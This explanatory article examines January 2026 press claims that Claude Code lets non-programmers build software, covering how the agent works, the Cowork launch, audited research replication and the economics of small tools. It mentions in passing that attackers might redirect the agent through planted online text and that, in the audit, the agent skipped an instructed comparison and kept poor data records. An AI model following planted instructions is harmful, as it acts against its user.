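# Non-Programmers and Claude Code in January 2026: The Claim That AI Democratizes Software

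## What Claude Code is and how it reached people who do not program

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the program reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer to carry it out. Anthropic built it for professional developers, but in January 2026 newspapers and magazines reported that people who had never written code were using it to make their own websites, apps and small tools. Several articles took this as a sign that programming was passing from a trained minority to the general public. In The Week's *Claude Code* (2026), Theara Coleman wrote that the tool "hints at a more democratized digital era."

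### How a coding agent works

The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *2025: The year in LLMs*, defined coding agents as systems that write code, run it, inspect the results and then try again. Each is built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A model alone only produces text. Claude Code is the layer of software around the model. When the model's output calls for a tool, such as opening a file or running a command, Claude Code carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

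Suppose a user keeps a spreadsheet of a town's bakeries in a folder, starts Claude Code there and asks it to build a website with a map. The agent lists the files, opens the spreadsheet and finds columns of names and street addresses. It writes a web page and a short script that converts each address into a latitude and longitude for a pin on the map. Then it runs the script, which stops with an error because one row has no address. Claude Code passes the error message to the model, the model rewrites the script to skip empty rows, and the second run finishes. The agent checks that the page loads and tells the user which file to open, how many bakeries are on the map, and which one it left out. The user looks at the map and asks for bigger pins, and the agent repeats the process.

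The user in this example never reads the script. They describe what they want at the start and judge the result at the end. Their judgement matters because some mistakes raise no error. The agent caught the missing address because the script crashed, but a pin in the wrong street would not have crashed it, and only someone who knew the town would have spotted the mistake.

Casey Newton, who writes a technology newsletter and whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, described a real project that went much like this in Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*. Newton had a working prototype of a personal website within a couple of minutes, then spent an hour requesting changes in plain English.

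An ordinary chatbot could have written the same bakery script, but the user would then have had to save it in the right place, install whatever it depended on, run it, and paste the error message back into the chat. Claude Code does these steps itself, which requires access that a chatbot on a web page lacks. It can read and change everything in the folder where the user starts it, reach files elsewhere with permission, and run any command the user could type. With an add-on, it can also operate the Chrome browser. In *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that the real difference from web chatbots is who carries the risk. He attributed it to "a different philosophy about risk and responsibility" rather than to any specific feature.

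Some controls reduce that risk. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that a user can undo the edit, but these copies don't cover changes to a live website or a remote database. Willison noted that at the end of 2025 most coding agents also asked for confirmation before almost every action. This is a weaker safeguard for someone who cannot tell what a command would do. According to Anthropic, newer versions of Claude Code normally start in a mode where a second program screens actions and blocks risky ones.

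### Vibe coding

The press often called what these newcomers were doing "vibe coding." Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, coined the term in a social media post in early February 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced within days. Karpathy described a way of working in which a person can "forget that the code even exists." They accept every change the AI proposes without reading it, paste in error messages without comment, and ask for random changes until a stubborn bug goes away. Karpathy, an expert programmer, recommended the method only for "throwaway weekend projects."

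The software engineer Martin Fowler has since tried to keep the term to that meaning. In *Vibe Coding*, Fowler (2026) defined it as building an application by prompting a model, trying the result and prompting for changes, without looking at the code. He uses "agentic programming" for the work of professionals who let an AI write everything but still review it. Many people call both "vibe coding". Non-programmers, meaning people neither trained nor paid to write code, cannot review code that they cannot read, so unless they find someone to review it, whatever they build with Claude Code is vibe-coded in Fowler's sense.

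The practice slightly predates Claude Code, which was first released about three weeks after Karpathy's post. The post described work in a rival product, Cursor, in which Karpathy still copied error messages back to the model by hand, a step that a coding agent also takes over. In December, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) said AI had become able that year to build impressive programs "simply via English", and singled out Claude Code for running on the user's own machine instead of on a website.

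### When it came out

Anthropic first released Claude Code on February 24, 2025, as a "limited research preview" for developers, announced in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). General release followed on May 22, 2025, announced in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025). Two of the January articles date the tool's debut differently. Coleman, in The Week, gave May 2025, the date of the general release. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, gave February 2024, a year too early.

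Neither launch was aimed at the general public. Anthropic said it released the preview to learn how developers use Claude for coding, and the general release added extensions for two code editors that professionals use. Lee recalled that when he first wrote about the tool, in May 2025, few non-programmers had heard of it. Anthropic added a browser version in October. On November 24 it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and put Claude Code into its desktop app. The wider public took notice about a month later.

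### Why the surge came over the holidays

Bradley Olson of the Wall Street Journal wrote in *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm* (2026) that coders spent their holiday breaks on a "Claude bender", and that the enthusiasm spread in January to people who were not engineers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios in *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026) that the new models were a noticeable improvement but not a huge change. She thought the real catalyst was the winter holiday, which gave people time to set up the tool and experiment.

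Others put more weight on the model. Willison (2026) wrote on January 4 that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. His review of 2025 also reproduced estimates by the research group METR of the longest software tasks, measured in hours of human work, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimates rose from under 30 minutes for the best models of 2024 to nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

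Toner and Willison can both be right, because small gains in reliability compound over a long job. In a hypothetical project of twenty steps, where the agent cannot repair a failure at any step, a 95 percent success rate per step gives the whole project about a 36 percent chance of succeeding. A 99 percent rate raises that to about 82 percent. A professional can rescue a build that goes wrong halfway, so greater reliability mainly saves them time. For someone who cannot read the code, it may determine whether they end up with a working program.

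Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription business Every, told Axios that as late as early summer 2025, users still had to understand a program's underlying structure and perhaps look at the code, and the tools "would get lost or go off the rails." Axios credited the improvement since then to Claude Code's conversational interface and its full access to files. But the tool could already search, edit and run code on the user's machine in February 2025, so a better model can explain what happened ten months later, while file access cannot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) also described an improved planning mode, which asks the user clarifying questions and writes an editable plan before it starts. That would help anyone who knows what they want but lacks the vocabulary to specify it.

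Cost was also a factor. Anthropic limits how much subscribers can use its models. When it released Opus 4.5, it removed the separate caps on its Opus models and raised the overall limits for its more expensive plans. From December 25 to 31, its *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025), which covered Claude Code, doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for individual subscribers, including anyone who signed up that week.

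Nobody has separated these causes, and they arrived too close together to separate using press reports. The timing suggests that none of them acted alone. Opus 4.5 had been out for a month before the excitement peaked, which supports Toner's emphasis on free time. But Claude Code had also been on sale throughout the summer holidays of 2025, with a weaker model, and had remained a programmers' tool.

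### What a newcomer had to get past

Axios saw it as an advantage that Claude Code ran in the terminal, the text window for typing commands to a computer, because programmers already work there. For everyone else, the terminal was the first obstacle. Anthropic's setup instructions from September 2025 told users to have a terminal open and "a code project to work with", which non-programmers would not have. Users could then install Claude Code through Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, or try a newer installer that was still in beta.

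Anthropic now publishes a gentler introduction, *Terminal guide for new users*, which tells readers they do not need to know how to code. Most of the setup is pasting in one line and logging in. The guide also describes what can go wrong. Mouse clicks do nothing in the terminal, and Windows has two similar-looking command windows that accept different commands. Even after a successful installation, a user may see "command not found" because the computer is not searching the right folder. The fix is to paste in two more lines that a beginner will not understand.

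By the time of the surge, people could avoid this by using the desktop app or the web version. Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried several interfaces for Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*, found the app the friendliest for people with no coding background. Some newcomers had help or encouragement from people they knew. Newton's boyfriend installed Claude Code for him, and the blogger Matt Yglesias, whom Lee quoted, opened the command line because friends urged him to. It is unknown how many people without such support gave up during installation.

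Claude Code cost $20 a month on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. A small project could fit within the Pro plan, but long agent sessions use far more of a plan's allowance than ordinary chat does. Willison judged that heavy users of these tools would save a lot of money by paying $200 a month instead of paying by the amount of text processed.

### Cowork

On January 12, 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who are not developers. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that developers had begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Olson that Anthropic made Cowork because so many non-coders were trying Claude Code. His team built Cowork in about ten days, largely with Claude Code.

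Cowork replaces the terminal with a tab in Anthropic's desktop app. The user picks a folder, describes a task and watches a list of steps fill in as the agent works. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, called it regular Claude Code in "a less intimidating default interface", with the one technical addition that it runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent out of folders the user has not shared. Willison asked it which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. It found 46 recent files, ran 44 searches of his site to check what he had already published, and produced a useful shortlist, although one item had been published elsewhere and was never meant for the blog.

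Anthropic's own examples were similar: sorting a downloads folder, turning screenshots into an expenses spreadsheet, and drafting a report from scattered notes. The company described Cowork as a more approachable form of the agent "for non-coding tasks." Such uses complicate the claim that AI democratizes programming. The agent may write and run code to rename a thousand photographs, but the user ends up with renamed photographs and no new program, so growth in Cowork users does not necessarily mean that more people are making software.

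The first version of Cowork ran only on Macs. According to AI Central's *Cowork* (2026), it also had no memory between sessions and could not share chats or sync to the web or a phone. Anthropic warned that the agent could delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers might try to redirect it through text planted online. Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026) reported that only Max subscribers could use it at launch, so for the first few days the edition meant for ordinary people cost at least five times as much as the cheapest plan that included Claude Code. Anthropic extended it to Pro subscribers on January 16 and to business plans on January 23. The Windows version came on February 10, so throughout the weeks of heaviest press attention, newcomers with Windows computers still had to start with Claude Code.

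## What the January 2026 coverage reported and how it was put together

The coverage began a few days before Anthropic released Cowork, and the early articles relied on people who already worked in or around the technology industry. On January 7, Axios wrote that an easy-to-use coding tool was a game changer for "the 99% of people" who had always had to rely on software made by others. It gave no source for the figure, which covers everyone who could benefit, whether or not they had tried the tool. Axios interviewed only Shipper and Toner, and no user who was new to programming appears in the article. It did warn, as later articles did not, that a working prototype is very different from a secure application that a business can rely on, and that turning one into the other often still takes a real programmer.

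### The Atlantic's users

The Atlantic's *Move Over, ChatGPT* (2026) appeared the week Cowork launched and described individual users. Alex Lieberman, a co-founder of the media company Morning Brew, had made "iMessage Wrapped" without writing any code. The web app analyzes nearly a million of his text messages in the style of Spotify's yearly listening summaries. One chart compares how often he writes "lol" and "haha," and another lists people he stopped answering. Annika Lewis, who runs a crypto foundation and called herself "fairly nontechnical," had built a tool that scans her fridge and suggests recipes to save trips to the store. She wanted to connect it to Instacart next so it could order the groceries. Sara Du, the founder of an AI start-up called Ando, had linked Claude Code to her messages. She could ask it to find all the property listings she had sent in the past month and put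 them in a table. The Atlantic did not report how long any of this took.

Lieberman was better placed than the article suggests. The Atlantic identified him only with Morning Brew, but he also co-founded Tenex. According to Mixergy's *Why is Morning Brew's founder selling "AI Transformation"?*, Tenex advises companies on AI and has developers who use AI to build software for clients. That doesn't make him a programmer, but few newcomers have a business partner and a staff who build software with AI for a living. Du runs an AI company, and she got a table of listings, which is useful but not a new program. Lewis comes closest to an ordinary user, although she too works in a technical industry.

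The Atlantic's writer, who had no professional programming experience, also tested Claude Code. The writer had a personal website within minutes of installing it and at least a dozen projects within days, including a news feed that chooses articles based on past reading. Newton's website for Platformer was a similar experiment. Yglesias, whom Lee quoted, wrote on December 26 that he had ignored the tool because he was not a programmer. Many of the non-programmers in this coverage were writers, partly because writers produced it. Writers may also be unusually good at using a tool that works from clear prose descriptions.

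The article reported that Claude Code had "seemingly yet to take off outside Silicon Valley," and gave the intimidating setup and the $20 monthly price as reasons. Lieberman thought the tool was a bigger moment than the arrival of ChatGPT but agreed that the rest of the world had not seen it yet. The writer also cautioned that some of the uses in the article probably required technical know-how.

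### The audited political science paper

The remaining user in The Atlantic's coverage, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, is the only person in these articles whose result someone else checked in detail. In 2020, Hall and three co-authors published a study of universal vote-by-mail, the policy of sending every registered voter a ballot. Counties in California, Utah and Washington adopted it at different times, so they could compare counties with and without it. They found that turnout rose by about two percentage points and neither party gained much. On January 3, 2026, Hall released a new paper that Claude Code had produced in about an hour. The paper repeated the original analysis and extended it to the elections of 2020 through 2024.

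According to The Atlantic, an audit found only a few minor errors of the kind a human might make. Straus and Hall (2026) reached that conclusion in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* about the parts that followed the original study. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, collected the new data by hand and compared it with Claude Code's. Claude Code reproduced the original estimates exactly and correctly identified the first election under the new rules for 29 of 30 California counties. It missed the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, but these omissions made little difference. Claude Code estimated that the policy raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points, and Straus estimated 0.4.

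The Atlantic left out the next sentence of the summary, which covers the analyses that Claude Code designed itself. The errors in those analyses were "significantly more severe," and the authors concluded that AI agents need expert oversight to produce accurate papers. Claude Code never ran a comparison it was instructed to make between the years up to 2018 and the years after. It also combined several checks in one table without clearly explaining them and kept poor records of how it gathered its data.

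Straus also found a deeper problem. California began mailing ballots to all its voters in 2020, so some counties that Claude Code counted as lacking the policy had it. The agent had followed the original definition correctly but did not account for a new law that had made it outdated. In a podcast interview with Matt Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Hall said that most human research assistants would probably have done the same.

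Finding these faults required knowledge of the subject. Hall told Grossmann that his project was close to a best case, because it copied an existing design and used well-organized public data. During the run, he typed very little beyond telling the agent to continue. But he had supplied the old paper and its data, and had used the ordinary Claude chatbot to turn them into a long file of instructions with a test at the end of each stage. He advised other researchers to learn to do the analysis themselves first. Hall's case is good evidence that Claude Code can save an expert a great deal of time, but weak evidence about what a beginner could do.

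### The Wall Street Journal and Fortune

The Journal said in its January 17 headline that "Even Non-Nerds Are Blown Away." Olson quoted interviews with four people, Anthropic's Cherny and three software executives: Malte Ubl of Vercel, Andrew Duca of Awaken Tax and David Hsu of Retool. Vercel profits when more people build websites and apps with Claude Code and similar tools, because it helps host them. Olson also reported that many people who had never learned to code had described on social media how they built a first program, but he named none of them. The article's traffic figures cover Claude as a whole and do not separate out beginners.

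At the end, Olson quoted Hsu, who said that the bigger story would come when the technology went beyond software engineering, and asked how far it would go. Hsu did not seem to agree with the headline, because he was still expecting a change that it described as already under way.

Nolan's Fortune article of January 24 was based on a single interview, again with Cherny. She wrote that Claude Code had attracted attention far beyond the engineers it was built for. Eleven days earlier, in her report on Cowork, she had written that Claude Code's name and coding interface had put non-developers off. Both can be true, since people can hear about a tool and still not want to use it, but the later article offered little evidence that non-developers had changed their minds. It mentioned unnamed users "without any programming background" who had booked theater tickets, filed taxes and monitored tomato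 plants. Cherny's own examples were of Cowork, which he used to message colleagues who had not updated a shared spreadsheet. He had also heard of a researcher who used it to search museum archives for basketry.

Cherny was a source for The Atlantic, the Journal and Fortune, and he and his company gave accounts of these new users that were not entirely consistent. The Journal traced Cowork to noncoders, and Anthropic's launch post traced it to developers. The Atlantic described a group in between, made up of product managers, salespeople and designers in Silicon Valley, whose interest Cherny called "hugely surprising." They are non-programmers by any ordinary definition, but they work beside programmers and can ask them for help. When an article refers to "noncoders" without naming anyone, it could mean these people or the general public.

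Fortune used the word "democratize" more carefully than The Week did. Nolan presented the idea that these tools will democratize coding as a claim made by technology companies, and she left open whether the tools would do that or slowly erode a stable profession.

### Five users outside the industry

The best evidence about ordinary people came from a New York Times article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted on January 26 as *This AI tool is going viral. Five ways people are using it*. The article described five users, none of whom worked in technology.

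| User | Occupation | What they made | When, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Hindes, 38, Melbourne | Assistant principal at a school for autistic children | A program that looks at clothes through a laptop camera and tells him which of his three daughters owns them | January 2026; within an hour |
| Rob Stephenson, 51, New York | Art and architecture photographer | A website with an interactive map of his photographs and sound recordings of the city | Began using Claude Code in November 2025; about a day |
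| Chris Roberts, 36, St. Louis | Assistant prosecuting attorney | AlertAssist, a phone app that sends a mass text to the user's contacts in an emergency | August 2025; time not reported |
| Anne Haubo Dyhrberg, 35, Newark, Delaware | Assistant professor of finance | A stock trading simulator for her class | January 2026; a working demo within two hours |
| Joe Bacus, 38, St. Louis | Owner of a four-person welding and metal fabrication business | An assistant that connects to his calendar, email and spreadsheets to handle estimates, jobs and contracts | December 2025; time not reported |

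Hindes best fits the popular picture of a non-programmer making software with AI. He had tried to teach himself to code several times and given up each time. To make the laundry sorter, he photographed his daughters' clothes so that the program could learn whose were whose, and he now holds each item up to the camera. He could tell at once whether it worked. He has since started a program to guide the girls through their morning routine as a game.

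The other four had varying amounts of experience and help. Bacus's assistant is the most striking result of the five because he described himself as a skilled laborer who barely passed high school, but he had spent a few months teaching himself to build such tools. Haubo Dyhrberg first had the idea for her simulator during the pandemic and discussed it with her husband, a software engineer, but it seemed too daunting then. She built the demo quickly once she had Claude Code, though she had an expert at home if she needed one. Finance professors often write some code to analyze data, but the Times did not report whether she had. Stephenson had imagined a site like his a couple of years earlier and assumed it would cost thousands of dollars. When Claude Code could not solve a problem, he asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for ideas. Once the basic version worked, he added features he had never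 planned, including a shuffle button.

At least one person with a full-time job in another field made a working phone app before the recent improvement in the tool that much of the coverage credited for the surge. Roberts built AlertAssist with Claude Code and Cursor three months before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Stephenson started in November and may also have begun with an older model. Roberts called his app's design "very basic," so a better model might well have given him more.

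### What The Week kept and what it changed

Coleman's explainer in The Week summarizes coverage from the Journal, The Atlantic and New York magazine's news site, Intelligencer, and credits all three. It contains no interviews of its own. Its sentence about people with "little to no coding experience" who build their own websites, programs and apps closely resembles one in the Times, which it does not mention. Both articles also date the tool's debut to May.

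The third credited source, Intelligencer's *How Claude Reset the AI Race*, is mainly about programmers. It opens with Karpathy's remark that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Intelligencer reported that many workplaces had struggled to find productive uses for AI and that programming was the clearest exception. It explained that writing software with AI now meant mastering a long list of things, including subagents, permissions, plugins and hooks. That list would probably discourage a reader who has never used a terminal. The Week used only a passage from this article about developers' hopes and fears for their jobs.

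The Week repeated The Atlantic's statement that "seemingly everyone in tech" was using Claude Code over the winter break. Coleman then added, in her own words, that engineers and noncoders alike had found many uses for it. She left out nearly everything The Atlantic had reported about the limits of the tool's audience, including its observation that Claude Code had apparently not caught on outside Silicon Valley, its remarks about setup and price, and its caution about technical know-how. She did keep some criticism of the tool itself, including the point that it gets stuck on complicated programming tasks and sometimes has trouble with simple ones.

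That omission matters because the claim of democratization is about who uses the tool. Coleman introduced the word in her opening paragraph; neither the Journal nor The Atlantic had used it. Someone who read only The Week would have had no reason to think that the noncoders mostly worked in the technology industry.

### The MRI viewer and the tomato plant

In one of the most repeated examples, The Week reported that "one user" had made a custom viewer for his MRI scan. The Atlantic called him "one executive," and the Journal named him as Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. Lütke had explained in a post on X, which nkko excerpted in *Using Claude AI to Create HTML Viewer for MRI Data*, that his annual scan came on a USB stick and required commercial Windows software to open. He ran Claude on the stick, asked for a viewer that would work in a web browser, and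 liked the result better than the commercial program.

Lütke is an experienced programmer who, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Tobi Lütke on Creating Shopify for Americans as a German in Canada*, created several open-source software libraries. In his prompt for the viewer, he named a specific image conversion program, an output folder and the file that should serve as the main page. His success does not show that someone without his background would have got the same result from a vaguer request, though they might have. The Journal also reported that the software would "analyze" the scan, which sounds like a medical interpretation, although Lütke had asked for a way to look through the images and reports.

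The tomato plant story is harder to trace. The Atlantic reported that people were using Claude Code to grow plants and that, with the right equipment, it could monitor soil moisture, leaf temperature and carbon dioxide. It added that nobody should expect to start the program and get a tomato plant. In the Journal, Cherny said that "one person" had connected a webcam and was watching their tomato plants grow. He did not describe the person's background. A week later, Fortune said that users with no programming background were monitoring tomato plants, but it gave no source.

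The best-known project of this kind belonged to a developer. The blog post *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes how Martin DeVido gave Claude control of a plant named Sol. About every half hour, Claude checked the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture and decided whether to turn on the light, heat mat, fan or water pump. Numerama covered the experiment on its 43rd day in *A Single Ai Facing a Plant*, before the Journal's article came out. DeVido had spent several months building the system, according to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*. In his retrospective, *CLAUDE + SOL*, he wrote that he had spent the past year designing the software that surrounds AI agents and that much of it was custom. The system may therefore not have run on Claude Code.

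The sensors The Atlantic described closely match DeVido's, though no source identifies him as Cherny's "one person," and a beginner could plausibly point a webcam at a plant. Nobody has identified the non-programmer whom Fortune described. Until someone does, the tomato plant should not count as evidence of what untrained people can do.

Some of the other examples appear to have come from Anthropic. After the Cowork launch, Cherny posted a list of unexpected uses on X, including monitoring plant growth and recovering wedding photos from a hard drive. *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude desktop agent that works in your files* quotes the list from a VentureBeat report. The Journal mentioned both uses a few days later, and gave no source or name for the photo recovery. It may have found the photo story separately. If it didn't, it took a company's description of its own customers and reported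 it as what "people" were doing.

In both cases, later accounts made the user sound less expert. They left out that one user was an executive who could program, and they said that another, whose background was unknown, had never programmed. There is no sign that any journalist intended this. Summaries lose detail, and prior coding experience is easy to cut from a story about surprising newcomers because it makes the story less surprising.

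### What the cases can show

The named cases show that some people without programming jobs got working software from Claude Code, in some cases within an hour or two. Hindes's laundry sorter is documented well enough to establish this on its own, and it also shows that the phenomenon wasn't limited to engineers posting about their hobbies.

The five examples in the Times article cannot show how often newcomers succeed. If 100,000 beginners had tried Claude Code over the holidays and only 2 percent had gotten what they wanted, there would still have been 2,000 satisfied users, many more than the five the Times needed. The Times did not explain how it found these five, but people whose projects failed rarely post about them, and an article about ways people are using a tool would not include those who gave up during installation. Calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too,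 which is why Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is a different kind of evidence.

The choice of interviewees was also skewed toward people in technology. Axios, The Atlantic, the Journal, Fortune and the Times quoted about fifteen people by name from interviews, including the five users in the Times. Of the other ten, eight worked for technology or crypto organizations or had founded a technology company, and two, Toner and Hall, were researchers. Several of the eight sold AI products or services. They may well have been right about the tool, but their accounts are weak evidence of how it felt to someone who had never heard of it.

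In nearly every case, the only evidence that the software worked was the user's own report. That is enough for a laundry sorter or a recipe tool, where a failure does little harm. AlertAssist needs stronger evidence, because an emergency app can appear to work for months and then fail when someone needs it. Roberts said that it works, and the Times reported no test of it.

Most of these projects were also very new when the articles covered them. When the Times interviewed Hindes, his program was about a week old. Haubo Dyhrberg had downloaded Claude Code that Monday, and her students would not try the simulator until the semester began two weeks later.

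## The case that Claude Code opens programming to everyone

The success stories of January 2026 were few and came mostly from people close to the technology industry, but the optimists' main argument is economic and doesn't depend on those stories being typical. For decades, a lot of useful software went unwritten because hiring a programmer would have cost more than solving the problem was worth. A coding agent removes most of that cost, and the person with the problem usually understands it better than a hired programmer would. If that is right, a shopkeeper or a teacher can now make a tool that no company would have sold them and that they couldn't have afforded to commission.

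### Software that never had a budget

Paul Ford, a writer and programmer who used to run the software consultancy Postlight, described this unmet demand in a New York Times essay of February 18. DeLong (2026) reprinted long extracts in *CROSSPOST*. Ford has a friend at an immigration nonprofit who clicks through many screens to produce critical reports. He knows of small-business owners who run everything by email and lose orders, and his doctor spends appointments typing into the hospital's record system. Ford believes that millions or even billions of software products "don't exist but should." The people who want them can't afford them, so they make do with spreadsheets and to-do lists.

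Willison (2026) quoted figures from Ford, who used to estimate software costs for a living. Ford would have paid $25,000 for the recent overhaul of his personal website. He would once have charged $350,000 to clean up a friend's large data set and make it easy to explore, assuming a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of work. He now does such jobs in his spare time on a $200-a-month Claude plan, "when the stars align and my prompts work out." His figures show how expensive custom software used to be, but because he is a veteran, they do not show what a beginner can do.

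Software companies leave this gap unfilled because they need many customers for each product. Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Malleable software*, explained that trying to satisfy everyone bloats a product, so good teams decline most requests and leave "a long tail of niche needs unserved." They retold the physician Atul Gawande's example of a neurosurgeon and an IT analyst who reworked the records software in the surgeon's department, adding a faster screen for neurosurgery visits. Few departments have an analyst available for such work.

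The idea is more than twenty years old. Shirky (2004), in *Situated Software*, used that name for programs made for one social setting, such as those his students at New York University wrote. In a passage that McMullan (2005) quoted, Shirky wrote that designers considered a few dozen users "an absurd target population," and that usually only banks and research labs could pay for software fitted to a small group. Shirky called the remedy "downsourcing," a term Sippey (2004) picked out in *clay on situated software*, and meant by it that programming was turning from a job into a common skill. But about half of Shirky's students were already technologists.

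### The wallpaper calculator

*The Claude Code Moment* (Fabisevich, 2026) retells a story from the podcast Hard Fork, which had asked listeners who were not developers how they used Claude Code. A woman who sells wallpaper to interior decorators had built a calculator with it. Decorators enter their wall sizes, and the calculator shows how much paper to buy and a diagram of the layout. She used to work this out by hand in Adobe's design programs.

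These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a freelancer charges $75 an hour and needs 40 hours to discuss, build and revise the calculator, for a fee of $3,000. The calculator would save the owner half an hour a week, or 25 hours over a 50-week year. If she values her time at $30 an hour, that saving is worth $750 a year. She would need four years to earn back the fee, so she sensibly keeps doing the work by hand. With Claude Code, she pays $20 for one month and spends a five-hour afternoon, worth $150. The calculator then pays for itself in about eleven weeks.

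Most of that cost is her own time. If the job takes five afternoons instead of one, she spends $770 and needs about a year to break even. If she gives up after those five afternoons, she loses the $770. The argument therefore depends less on the subscription price than on how reliably beginners get something that works.

Her knowledge of the trade also matters. A customer might have a wall 12 feet wide and 8 feet high, and want paper 27 inches wide with a pattern that repeats every 25 inches. A programmer who knew nothing about wallpaper might divide the wall's area by the width of the paper and get about 43 feet. But the wall needs six full strips, each 100 inches long so that the pattern lines up, which comes to 50 feet. The customer would run out of paper. The owner would catch the mistake by testing the calculator on orders she had already filled. A freelancer could learn the same rule,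 but she would have to pay $75 an hour for the time.

### Who makes the argument

Cherny, the head of Claude Code, makes the broadest claim. At a Fortune conference in June, he said the tool "is democratizing people's ability to write software" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code*). He compared it to the printing press, which came when only about 10 percent of Europeans could read and scribes wrote for lords and kings. He said 50 million people in the world could code in the past, and "now everyone in this room can code." But he also said education took a couple of hundred years to catch up with the press, which suggests cheap tools can arrive long before most people can use them well.

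In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from spring 2026, Cherny also predicted that within three years 100 times as many people would be writing code or using agents to write it. Based on his figure of 50 million, that would be five billion people, more than half of humanity. His evidence about domain expertise is more persuasive. Anthropic had just held a hackathon, a programming contest, for the release of its Opus 4.7 model, and he said most of the winners were not professional engineers. They included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter. Contests attract unusually keen people, but these winners were judged on their results.

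Shipper, the Every chief executive whom Axios interviewed, made the narrower claim that a person can now build a complex app without looking at its code. Shipper (2025), in *Opus 4.5 Collapsed Six Months of Development Work Into One Week*, described an iPhone app that identifies a book from a photographed page, explains the passage and summarizes characters without spoilers. The app was ready for colleagues to test after a week, and he estimated that it would have taken a developer three to six months before AI. He had first tried an older Anthropic model and OpenAI's Codex, but gave up when they got stuck in loops of errors. Shipper is not a beginner, since he wrote that earlier models tended to fail unless he looked at the code himself.

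Newton is closer to the person the optimists have in mind, because the most complicated thing he can write is HTML, the markup language of web pages. In Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, he reported that after the website he added a blog. That took half a day, because the agent had to work through several online services in his browser and asked permission at every step. He then asked for a way to question his archive, which he had wanted for nearly five years. Claude Code exported 818 editions of his newsletter into text files and connected them to Claude in under half an hour. This is a good example of unmet demand, since no company would build a product for one columnist's back catalog. Newton does not understand the code behind any of it, and wrote that for now he was "not certain it matters."

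Joe Fabisevich, a software developer, bases his claim on teaching. He has volunteered for 12 years at Pursuit, a program that trains people from below the poverty line, including former Uber drivers and janitors. Last year the program shifted from conventional programming to building with AI. Fabisevich concluded that directing an agent has little to do with writing code and requires only "clarity of thought, creativity, and critical thinking skills." His students resemble the general public much more than the founders and writers in the January articles do. But they put in hundreds of hours over nine months, with help from teachers and volunteers. Their progress suggests that people with no technical background can learn to make software with AI, but not that anyone can do it in an afternoon. Pursuit's record of placing 80 percent of students in technology jobs comes from its older developer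 course.

### Software for one household

Most of these tools have very few users, and some optimists see that as their main appeal. In *An app can be a home-cooked meal*, Sloan (2020) described BoopSnoop, a photo and video messaging app that Robin Sloan, a novelist who also programs, made for a family of four. Sloan argued that people learn to cook for many reasons besides becoming chefs, and that they could learn to program in the same spirit. The app took a week to make, and about half of that time was spent on Apple's procedures for approving and installing software. In *Five years of home-cooked apps*, Sloan (2025) compared Claude to a food processor for such home cooks.

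Others expected the practice to spread well before Claude Code became popular. Willison (2023) quoted a prediction by Geoffrey Litt, the lead author of *Malleable software*, that all computer users would soon be able to make small tools from scratch. Appleton's *Home-Cooked Software and Barefoot Developers* forecast a "golden age" of such software. Fabisevich's *Scribblenauts For Software* (2025) described the cost of a throwaway tool as already "practically zero," giving the example of a chat-bubble generator for his slides that took five minutes. By July 2026, Sarwar's *Claude redefined my bond with Macs* (2026) reported that he had built more apps in two weeks than he had downloaded in months.

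The optimists' case is strongest for tools like family apps, because a mistake affects only a few people, who can tell the maker directly. Cherny told Fortune (2026) in February that he still checked Claude's code and that nobody could yet be "totally hands-off," especially when many people run the program.

### Four meanings of "democratize"

The word "democratize" covers several claims. Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, warned against using it as a stand-in for "all things good." Her *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?* draws on *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) to separate wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it, sharing its benefits and governing it. Software that people make with AI raises four similar questions: who can make it, who can afford to, who controls the tools, and who gains.

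The January claims were mostly about who can make software. When Coleman, Axios and the technology companies Nolan described spoke of opening up programming, they meant that people without training could now build things. Cases like Hindes's laundry sorter show that some of them can.

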